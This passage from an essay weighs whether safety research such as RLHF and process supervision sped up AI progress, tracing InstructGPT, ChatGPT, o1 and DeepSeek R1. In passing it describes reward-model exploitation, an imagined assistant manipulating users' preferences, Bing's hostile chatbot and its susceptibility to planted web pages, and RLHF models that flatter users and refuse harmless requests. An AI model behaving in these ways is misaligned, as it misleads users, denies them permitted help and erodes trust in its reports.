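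Open Philanthropy may still have weighed spillover when it assessed individual applications. But researchers choosing a topic had no warning that spillover would count against them, and several of the invitations would be odd for a funder with a strict rule against spillover. The foundation's 2017 grant to OpenAI fits the same pattern. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership through which it might influence the company's approach to safety and governance. It was prepared to support a company building more capable AI in return for a safety benefit elsewhere.

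### Other reasons for turning work down

Some kinds of alignment research get little charitable money, but that doesn't show that funders are worried about spillover, since they have documented several other reasons much better. Open Philanthropy's daggers are about tractability and expertise. Zhang recalled a few grants the LTFF wanted to make but could not, for legal or public-relations reasons. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* describes other funders that accept applications only at certain times, require a long track record or avoid anything controversial.

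These pressures continued to affect the LTFF until its managers decided to close it in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of them explains that some of the most exciting grants also created the most legal risk for the fund's parent organisation, particularly grants to individuals and companies and for work close to policy. Over time, the manager began to consider only grants the parent could comfortably handle. The manager does not cite capabilities spillover as a reason for holding back.

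The LTFF's managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a new scheme called Lightcone Commons, which was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators in the scheme rank projects, and each funder decides how far to follow each evaluator. A funder worried about spillover could follow evaluators who share that worry, without announcing a policy. The rest of the money went to the successor described in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. This fund takes applications from anyone at any time and pays for early projects that reduce risks from powerful AI. That scope is broad enough to let its staff decide how to treat spillover.

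Of the other reasons a funder might not support some research, the hardest to distinguish from restraint is that companies already pay for it. Ordinary RLHF, for example, is not among Open Philanthropy's 21 areas, although the guide does invite work on better ways of correcting human raters' mistakes. A foundation would leave ordinary RLHF off its list if it feared spillover into capabilities, but it would also do so if its only reason was that every major developer was already paying for it.

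What the foundation did write supports the second explanation. In the externalised-reasoning section, it asked for work that companies lack a reason to do. For research on misbehaviour, it wanted cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal rather than cases where the model makes a mistake, because the foundation expected developers to fix ordinary mistakes as they made models more capable. NSF's clause has a similar effect, since companies already try to improve accuracy on standard tasks. These criteria keep charitable money away from work that will happen anyway. They exclude some projects with spillover, but most of those would add little to the progress companies would make without them.

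The explanations also predict different behaviour when circumstances change:

| Main reason for refusing | If companies stopped paying for the work | If the results could stay private | If the funder hired a specialist in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Still refuses, perhaps more firmly | More willing to pay | Depends on the specialist's estimate of the spillover |
| Companies already pay | More willing to pay | Little change | Little change |
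| Lack of expertise | Little change | Little change | More willing to pay |

The first change is the most informative. Suppose a company closes a team that was developing better ways to train models from human feedback, and the researchers apply to a foundation. If the foundation had declined to fund such work only because the company was paying for it, it now has a reason to fund the team. If its concern was spillover into capabilities, it now has a stronger case for refusing, since nobody else is about to do the work. Real cases would be less clear, because the closure might also suggest that the research was not working.

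Funders could provide better evidence without identifying any applicant. When they reject a proposal, they could record the main reason and whether they would have funded the project if no company were interested in it, then publish the totals. In 2023, Parikh and Zhang reported that the LTFF was arranging for outside investigators to evaluate its past grants. Such evaluations can reveal spillover from funded projects, but they leave out the rejected ones.

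## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the safety method with the clearest commercial success, and two people who knew its history well have tried to estimate how much it sped up AI development. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, later guessed that his work there had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Oliver Habryka, a Long-Term Future Fund manager, thought that ChatGPT had brought it forward by two to four months and gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT. Christiano's figure covers only his own work, while Habryka's covers ChatGPT as a whole, but they still disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI development.

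### How it works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. This works well when somebody can write the reward as a formula, such as the score in a video game, but it is hard to write a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) learned the reward from people's choices instead.

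They worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices by giving every clip a score. Another network, the policy, controlled the behaviour and trained to earn high scores. If two clips have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

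exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Two clips with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly turn a gap in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Contractors kept judging new clips while the policy trained, because a policy can learn to exploit the mistakes of a reward model that never changes.

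Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, and the program learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback, without access to the real score. People judged less than 1% of what it did. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they had no formula for scoring. They presented the method as a step towards AI that pursues what people want, but also wrote that it could extend the reach of machine learning in general, so the possibility of spillover was clear from the start.

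### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models straight away, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up on summarising text brought the method close to production quality, and part of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, which resulted in InstructGPT.

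Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, which makes it an efficient way to train a reward model. Finally the model wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to score higher. For a prompt x and an answer y, PPO maximised the average of

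r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the supervised model gave to it. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from where it started, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model would be freer to find strange text that the reward model overrates.

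Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 about 135 times larger, because the small model followed the instructions in the prompt. This result shows how badly GPT-3 used what it had learned. The small model hadn't learned more than the large one, and it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size on a test of common misconceptions.

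Some of the improvement also came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. But Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, which is relevant to concerns about spillover.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), it was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT but different data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both user and assistant, and later ranked alternative replies. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. OpenAI didn't expect a hit. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT had a million within five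 days.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a forum post in early 2023. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AIs, and to train it to act in ways they judge well. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and because an AI might behave well until it could do serious damage faster than anyone could respond. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

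He thought basic solutions had to come before harder problems, because few people will work on the problems RLHF can't fix until someone has built it and seen those problems. A working system also lets researchers check their predictions about how it will fail. More ambitious proposals such as debate need the same main ingredient, a reward learned from an expensive judge. He also worried that an alignment community that avoided everything useful to industry might never learn how to turn an idea into a working system.

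Christiano argued that the spillover was small. He said RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that someone would have built it anyway by the time it did matter. He also argued that RLHF makes AI more useful without adding the capabilities most relevant to catastrophe. He compared holding it back to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He thought holding it back would also create an overhang, with slower progress now and more abrupt jumps later.

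In a footnote added long afterwards, he offered what he called wild guesses about his own effect on AI progress. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, but not among the top 10. He also guessed that this work sped up progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

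He conceded more about the benefits. He had expected researchers to move on quickly to debate and to methods that split hard tasks into easier parts, but most of this work went poorly with GPT-3 and only seemed to succeed with later models. It needed models about 100 times larger than he had estimated. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that succeeded at a smaller scale. He called this the strongest argument against the impact of his work. It weakens his case considerably, because the main reason for starting early was to reach the harder problems sooner.

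### Habryka's reply

Habryka was puzzled that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to revenue so soon after ChatGPT's launch. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Earlier chatbots had struggled commercially mainly because companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and RLHF solved that problem. ChatGPT then raised OpenAI's valuation and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

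Habryka had been warning about this bottleneck for two years. Safety researchers had generally answered that RLHF would not matter much commercially. Habryka recalled that they had not relied on the argument that others would build it anyway, because they also believed their own work was making a difference. Another commenter told Christiano that his work achieved nothing if others would have built RLHF, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal even if somebody would have done it eventually. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to the harms. If the work gave alignment researchers an extra year with RLHF, companies may have gained some of that year too.

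The $10 billion figure became less controversial once Habryka explained what it covered. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, counting internal spending at companies like Google, that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well products did. On those guesses, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of variation, and ChatGPT had to be responsible for only 8% to 20% of that to have a $10 billion effect. A commenter thought the investment figures were far too high, because $50 billion at one large company would pay for about 55,000 people working on AI. If the figures were lower, ChatGPT would have to be responsible for a larger share of the variation to have the same effect.

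Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment, but he accepted an increase of 2% to 5% under Habryka's broad definition. He guessed that this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release, counting all its effects, brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

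Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and would hasten AGI three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because it also included the expected effect of the extra spending on investment in later years and a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies.

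| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment in a single year | Less than a week |
| Christiano | The ChatGPT release as a whole | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The effects of ChatGPT, including its effect on the race | 8–16 weeks |

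None of these figures is for RLHF alone. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies at least four to eight weeks. Christiano did not estimate RLHF's share, but he thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. On that view, RLHF accounts for a small part of his one to four weeks.

### Two ways of assigning credit

Christiano suspected Habryka of handing out too much credit. If one product gets $10 billion, then GPT-3, cheap processors, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's early caution all have similar claims, and he thought the total would far exceed the amount by which AI investment could really have varied. He later noticed a flaw in this reasoning. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and their sizes do not. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion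 produce a typical variation, or standard deviation, of

√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion,

and not $1,000 billion. Each accounts for only 1% of the variance. A $10 billion effect from one product is therefore less extravagant than it first seemed to him.

Replaceability made ChatGPT's effect on investment harder to estimate. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because language models were already much better than the public realised, and that people would have found this out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out at the latest. He therefore preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If ChatGPT caused companies to spend an extra $10 billion a year, but GPT-4 would have had the same effect four months later, then ChatGPT added about $3.3 billion in total, even though a comparison of spending before and after the launch would show a rise of $10 billion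 a year.

Habryka put more weight on particular products and events. A few hit products have most of the impact, and Habryka cited a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. A launch like that might bring in competitors who stay, and Habryka worried about the number of companies in the race as well as its speed. Christiano agreed that new entrants might be the more important effect. If they stay, a calculation that only counts spending happening four months earlier leaves out much of the harm.

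Christiano traced the disagreement to a general difference in outlook. He thinks fundamentals drive technology, while Habryka thinks chance plays a larger role. Studying one launch can't settle this. But for a funder deciding whether to support RLHF in 2017, the relevant alternative was a world in which OpenAI's safety researchers worked on something else and whoever wanted a chatbot in 2022 used the best method then available, rather than simply a world without ChatGPT. The size of the spillover depends on how good that method would have been.

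### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

ChatGPT differed from the original GPT-3 in several ways besides RLHF. It had a stronger underlying model, it was trained on example dialogues, and anyone could use it for free on a simple website. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI offered to developers, comes closest to testing RLHF alone. OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning for 002 and RLHF for 003, which came out two days before ChatGPT.

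Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared 002 and 003 on several tasks. On 250 restaurant and shop reviews, with four worked examples in the prompt, 002 labelled 91.6% correctly and 003 labelled 87.2%. Without examples, 003 was more than 30% more accurate than 002, and about as accurate as 002 with examples. It also wrote much better rhyming verse. Its summaries were about 65% longer, which was sometimes a drawback. When asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for 002. Scale supplied the human feedback for 003 and had an interest in the model doing well.

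Both sides can use these results. On the reviews, RLHF seems to have added no ability beyond what a careful prompt could already bring out, which fits Christiano's view that the difference is modest. But most people don't write worked examples, so a model that does well without them is a much better product. Habryka's argument was about commercial value, so the comparison supports it more than the accuracy figures with examples suggest.

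The comparison also understates what human feedback contributed. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained 002 on human demonstrations and on its models' answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Because 002 had already learned from human ratings, the comparison measures only what reinforcement learning added. It may also reflect other changes, since OpenAI did not promise to use the same data for both models. Many people had mistaken 002 for an RLHF model, and in early 2025 forum users were still arguing in *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* over whether the company had misled them or just written unclear documentation. Impressions of RLHF from 2022 are therefore unreliable, because some came from a model trained without it.

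The chat interface may also explain part of ChatGPT's appeal. One of Christiano's supporters thought a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompts. Another commenter was unimpressed by conversations with 002 but found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. That comparison doesn't isolate the interface, because ChatGPT had RLHF and 002 did not. A fairer test would compare ChatGPT with 003, which had RLHF but no chat website. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, made roughly that comparison in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a chat wrapper around OpenAI's earlier instruction-following model, also trained with reinforcement learning, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, though it was worse at facts and at knowing its own limits. The chat format also helped with training,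 because contractors had a clear idea of how a helpful robot should talk but had been confused when asked to complete a text "in a nice way".

Patel also asked whether outsiders could have built ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold. Schulman thought that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, even with GPT-3.5. Several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers could have got "pretty close", but would have taken real work. This is the best evidence for Christiano's claim about substitutes, because Schulman knew the system best and, having invented PPO, had no obvious reason to play down reinforcement learning. However, the substitute would have been more laborious than simple imitation, and Schulman remarked that it looks a bit like reinforcement learning.

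The InstructGPT experiments point to a larger gap, with contractors preferring the RLHF model to the supervised one about 73% of the time. This figure measures how often one answer was better, not by how much. Ouyang and colleagues were also comparing RLHF with supervised training on demonstrations alone, and the several rounds of correction that Schulman had in mind would presumably have narrowed the gap. OpenAI also explained why imitation can teach a model to sound sure of facts it doesn't have. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the person writing the example answers from their own knowledge.

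Habryka saw further evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile towards users. From what Habryka could tell, Microsoft had spent a few months training it with the best alternative to RLHF, and the product was not commercially viable. If so, the lack of RLHF made the difference between a successful product and an unusable one. But the account of Microsoft's training methods was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done supervised training badly, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that 002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of them trained with RLHF, did not. Bing also searched the web, and users planted pages to influence its replies, a weakness that ChatGPT did not have at the time.

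Branwen did make a more general point in Habryka's favour. Average accuracy on ordinary tests can't show what will happen when thousands of people try to make a chatbot misbehave, and a company worried about its reputation cares about those cases. RLHF may help more with avoiding terrible answers than with writing good ones. But the InstructGPT results don't show such an advantage. The supervised model was the least toxic of those OpenAI tested, perhaps because its answers were short or poor, and the RLHF model produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT on different data, so these results aren't decisive.

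The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning made ChatGPT noticeably better, but that OpenAI could have launched something similar without it, probably somewhat later. It would have been much harder to do without human judgement of the model's own answers, since even the substitutes for reinforcement learning relied on that judgement. Christiano's low estimate is more plausible for PPO than for human feedback in general.

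### Would others have built it?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human judgements and described their own contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks. Habryka argued that, ChatGPT aside, Anthropic was the only laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and that it should not count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, an introduction to RLHF and later training methods, lists two examples that Habryka left out, both systems for which DeepMind used RLHF in 2022: GopherCite, which backs up its answers with quotations, and a dialogue agent called Sparrow.

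DeepMind was hardly an independent case, though. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there, and Irving had moved there from OpenAI. According to Huyen (2023), OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were still the only big players using RLHF in May 2023, although others were working on it. All three had ties to the same small group of safety researchers. Their early lead is what we would expect if those researchers had sped up the method's development, but we can't tell from it how soon anyone else would have developed RLHF.

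Christiano named Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3, as someone who might have invented RLHF independently. Schulman's account to Patel confirms the timing. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies commercialise their models. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Even if Christiano is right, Schulman could draw on years of work by OpenAI's safety team, and starting from nothing in 2020 would have taken longer.

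Habryka also cited the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, during which no capabilities team elsewhere produced a comparable product. The gap was more than two years, longer than the 18 months Habryka mentioned. But GPT-3.5 finished training only in early 2022, and Schulman's team spent most of that year building the chat assistant on it. That left little time for a rival to appear, especially as competitors would first have needed a model as good as GPT-3.5.

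A more recent remark by Schulman complicates the argument that such things are inevitable. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a 2025 interview, quotes him as saying that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If that is right, a feasible and very valuable system went unbuilt for about three years because nobody knew how to build it. This gives some support to Habryka's view, since it means that people who supply a missing idea can make a technology arrive much sooner. But GPT-3.5's capabilities came mostly from pretraining, so the remark fits better with another of Christiano's concessions. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their role in training large language models in the first place, rather than their work on RLHF.

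### RLHF beside checkable tasks

In 2023 Christiano called RLHF secondary for revenue. But a year later, Patel told Schulman that GPT-4 had gained about 100 Elo points since its release, enough for users to prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman replied that most of the gain came from post-training, the work developers do after a model's original training. That work included RLHF, better data, and repeated rounds of release and correction.

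Developers also found simpler ways to use human preferences. One is to generate many answers, keep those that a reward model scores highest and train on them. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Lambert estimates that it achieves at least 80% of the final performance of full RLHF. Meta combined the two methods to train Llama 3 in 2024 and used no reinforcement learning on freshly generated answers. This bears out Christiano's prediction that "hackier" methods could achieve much of what RLHF does, at least for PPO. However, both methods still rely on comparisons between answers, and DPO is derived from the RLHF objective.

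The largest change since 2025 has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether its code passes a set of tests, and the result is the reward. Nobody has to compare answers, and there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the shift to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 whose developers made this method central to its training. Several developers have gone further in 2026 by training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then teaching a single model to match each specialist's predictions word by word.

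RLHF remains useful where no program can check the answer, such as making a reply clear, helpful or pleasant to read. Lambert credits it with making models more flexible and engaging, and verifiable rewards with improving performance on checkable questions, a gain that can carry over to longer tasks. Developers still collect preference data, although AI systems now supply much of it. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference examples, roughly ten times as many as InstructGPT. Models trained with RLHF still tend to be wordy, flatter their users and refuse harmless requests.

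The newer training on verifiable rewards builds partly on RLHF. OpenAI's safety team had to build the infrastructure for reinforcement learning on large language models, and RLHF gave engineers years of practice with it before verifiable rewards became important. DeepSeek used a different algorithm from PPO, and researchers had trained programs on automatic scores, such as those in Atari games, long before they used human comparisons. So companies could have developed training on verifiable rewards without RLHF, but perhaps not as quickly. The estimates of one to four weeks and 8 to 16 weeks do not include this effect, because both cover ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition.

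## Process supervision and AI feedback

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions produced today's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024. By then safety researchers had spent about two years testing whether to reward a model's reasoning steps as well as its answers. If their research led to o1 and its successors, the spillover could be larger than RLHF's, because reasoning is clearly a general capability.

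### Rewarding answers or steps

Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each sound step. The two differ when a model reaches the right answer through faulty steps. For example, researchers at DeepMind asked a language model how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12.

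The answer is right, so outcome supervision gives the solution full reward. Process supervision rewards the first step and marks the second as wrong. If the model had instead written a sensible second step but made an arithmetic slip, 6 × 2 = 14, outcome supervision would give it no reward, and the model would get no signal that its first step was fine.

A garbled sentence about masks does no harm, but on other tasks a bad step can be the easiest way to a good result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, an action earns no reward for later changing users' preferences, so training doesn't push the assistant towards manipulation.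 Process supervision also favours reasoning that people can follow, but it requires someone who understands the task well enough to judge the steps.

Their experiment used grade-school problems. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong, but their reasoning differed more. Among the problems each model answered correctly, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These two figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's test this was differential progress, since the safety measure improved a good deal while accuracy hardly changed. In 2022, process supervision therefore looked like a safety method that did little to advance capabilities.

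### "Let's Verify Step by Step"

OpenAI got a different result the next year, with harder problems and far more data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 without RLHF write many solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake in a solution. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller test, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

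A process reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. In an invented example, two steps at 0.98 and 0.95 give a score of 0.93, while steps at 0.98 and 0.30 give 0.29. An outcome reward model, used for comparison, learned to predict only whether the final answer was right.

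For each of 500 test problems, each reward model chose one solution from as many as 1,860. The process model chose correctly 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than the outcome model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it on a small scale with identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. They found that process supervision again did better at every amount of data. They think DeepMind had found similar accuracy with the two methods because a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

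Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) limits the claim to "at least in the math domain" and suggests that the result may make developers more willing to adopt the method. OpenAI presented this as good news, but a funder worried about spillover would count it against the work, because it is a capability gain from a safety method.

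The result was narrower than the phrase suggests. A commenter on a forum copy of the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, pointed out that the experiments measured capabilities and supported the safety benefit only by analogy. Lightman and colleagues also deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. They showed how to pick the best of many attempts, which takes a lot of computation to do for every question, but did not train a model to reason better in a single attempt.

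### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

DeepSeek did train a model to reason better, and it managed without process supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose only rewards were for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the others:

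advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the format reward, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every step in an answer gets the same credit, whether the step is good or bad. This method is crude, but it raised the model's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also developed habits such as checking its work and trying another approach, although nobody had rewarded them directly.

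DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts for three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is too slow to scale up. And a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model, which takes extra resources. DeepSeek did find process reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is the use Lightman and colleagues had tested. It added that its failure didn't prove the approach could never work.

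The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek therefore matched OpenAI's first reasoning model without process supervision, by scaling up the kind of training that process supervision was supposed to improve on. That training, which rewards correct answers, did not come from the safety argument. Uesato and colleagues had taken it from an existing system called the Self-Taught Reasoner and used it as the outcome-based side of their comparison.

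They had also given a reason to expect this. In mathematics, wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, so rewarding answers indirectly teaches good steps. They expected the two kinds of supervision to diverge more in areas where bad behaviour can earn a high rating. R1's success is therefore weak evidence about whether process supervision would make models safer in those areas.

Even in mathematics, rewarding only answers made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to follow, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. People preferred the result, but performance fell slightly. This reward is based on word counts rather than an assessment of each step, so it isn't process supervision, but it shows that making reasoning more readable can carry an ordinary alignment tax.

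### Step rewards after R1

OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained o1, and describes it only as a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought (OpenAI, 2024). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a belief that OpenAI also used process reward models, but bases this on that brief description and OpenAI's earlier research. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calls these models a key ingredient of modern reasoning systems and cites R1 as an example, although DeepSeek had written that it did not use them for reasoning. Citations like this one make process supervision look more influential than it was.

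Accounts of training since R1 mostly describe outcome rewards as the default. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, note that most reinforcement learning methods for reasoning use them, and that process reward scores are often noisy. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) considers outcome rewards simpler, harder to exploit and more stable in large training runs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* finds that current process reward models often give high scores to steps that look plausible but are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on such scores may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. That would weaken the safety case for process supervision as well as hurt performance, because the method was meant to produce reasoning that people could trust.

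Rewards for reasoning have returned for tasks where a correct result isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek itself trained a verifier to find faults in whole mathematical proofs and used it to reward the model that wrote them. *Orchard* (2026) starts by rewarding coding agents for passing hidden tests, but tests can't distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one, so an AI judge reads the whole record of the agent's work and gives credit for steps such as writing a test that reproduces the fault. *VeriLogic* (2026) presents a system that rewards logical reasoning when a checker accepts its proof. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the open problem as adding step-level feedback without losing the reliability of checked answers.

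The term "process reward" now covers methods that differ from the original idea. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), researchers get step labels from people, automated judges or sampled continuations. In the last method, the model finishes the solution several times from a given step. If 6 of 8 attempts reach the right answer, the step might score 0.75. No person has to approve or even understand the step. Outside mathematics, a manipulative step that reliably led to a high rating would also score well, so the argument about manipulation no longer applies. Sampling continuations therefore keeps the more detailed training signal but loses much of the safety rationale.

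### Credit for the reasoning models

The strongest link between process supervision and o1 is shared personnel. OpenAI names 21 foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research, and four of them, including Lightman, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which has ten authors. The list also includes Francis Song, a name that also appears on DeepMind's 2022 paper. Whatever these researchers learned from rewarding steps was available to the o1 team, even if the final training method rewarded only answers.

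It is less clear that they were doing safety research. Gizbot's *ChatGPT Was a Happy Accident* quotes Lightman on the team's early days: "We were trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning." In an interview with the o1 team published by Sequoia Capital, Lightman similarly recalls spending a long time trying to teach language models mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. If better reasoning was the goal from the start, the alignment benefit was a further reason to do work OpenAI wanted anyway, and most of the work's effect on capabilities wasn't a side effect of safety research. A safety funder who refused to support such work in 2022 would have changed very little.

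R1 arrived four months after o1, but DeepSeek may have tried harder once o1 had shown that the approach worked, so the gap doesn't limit how large the spillover could be. DeepSeek also tested its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that predates o1 and so couldn't have learned from its reasoning. It reached 22.3% accuracy on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. The method evidently worked without copying OpenAI's outputs, though it needed a strong starting model, and DeepSeek got no meaningful gains from its own smaller models.

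Process supervision may have given OpenAI a modest head start through experience and perhaps through parts of a training method it has kept secret. Most of the gain in reasoning came from strong base models, checkable problems and a lot of computation, and safety research doesn't deserve much of the credit for those. Process supervision research clearly did contribute MATH-500, the set of 500 problems on which Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models. It became a standard benchmark, and R1 solved 97.3% of it.

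### Constitutional AI

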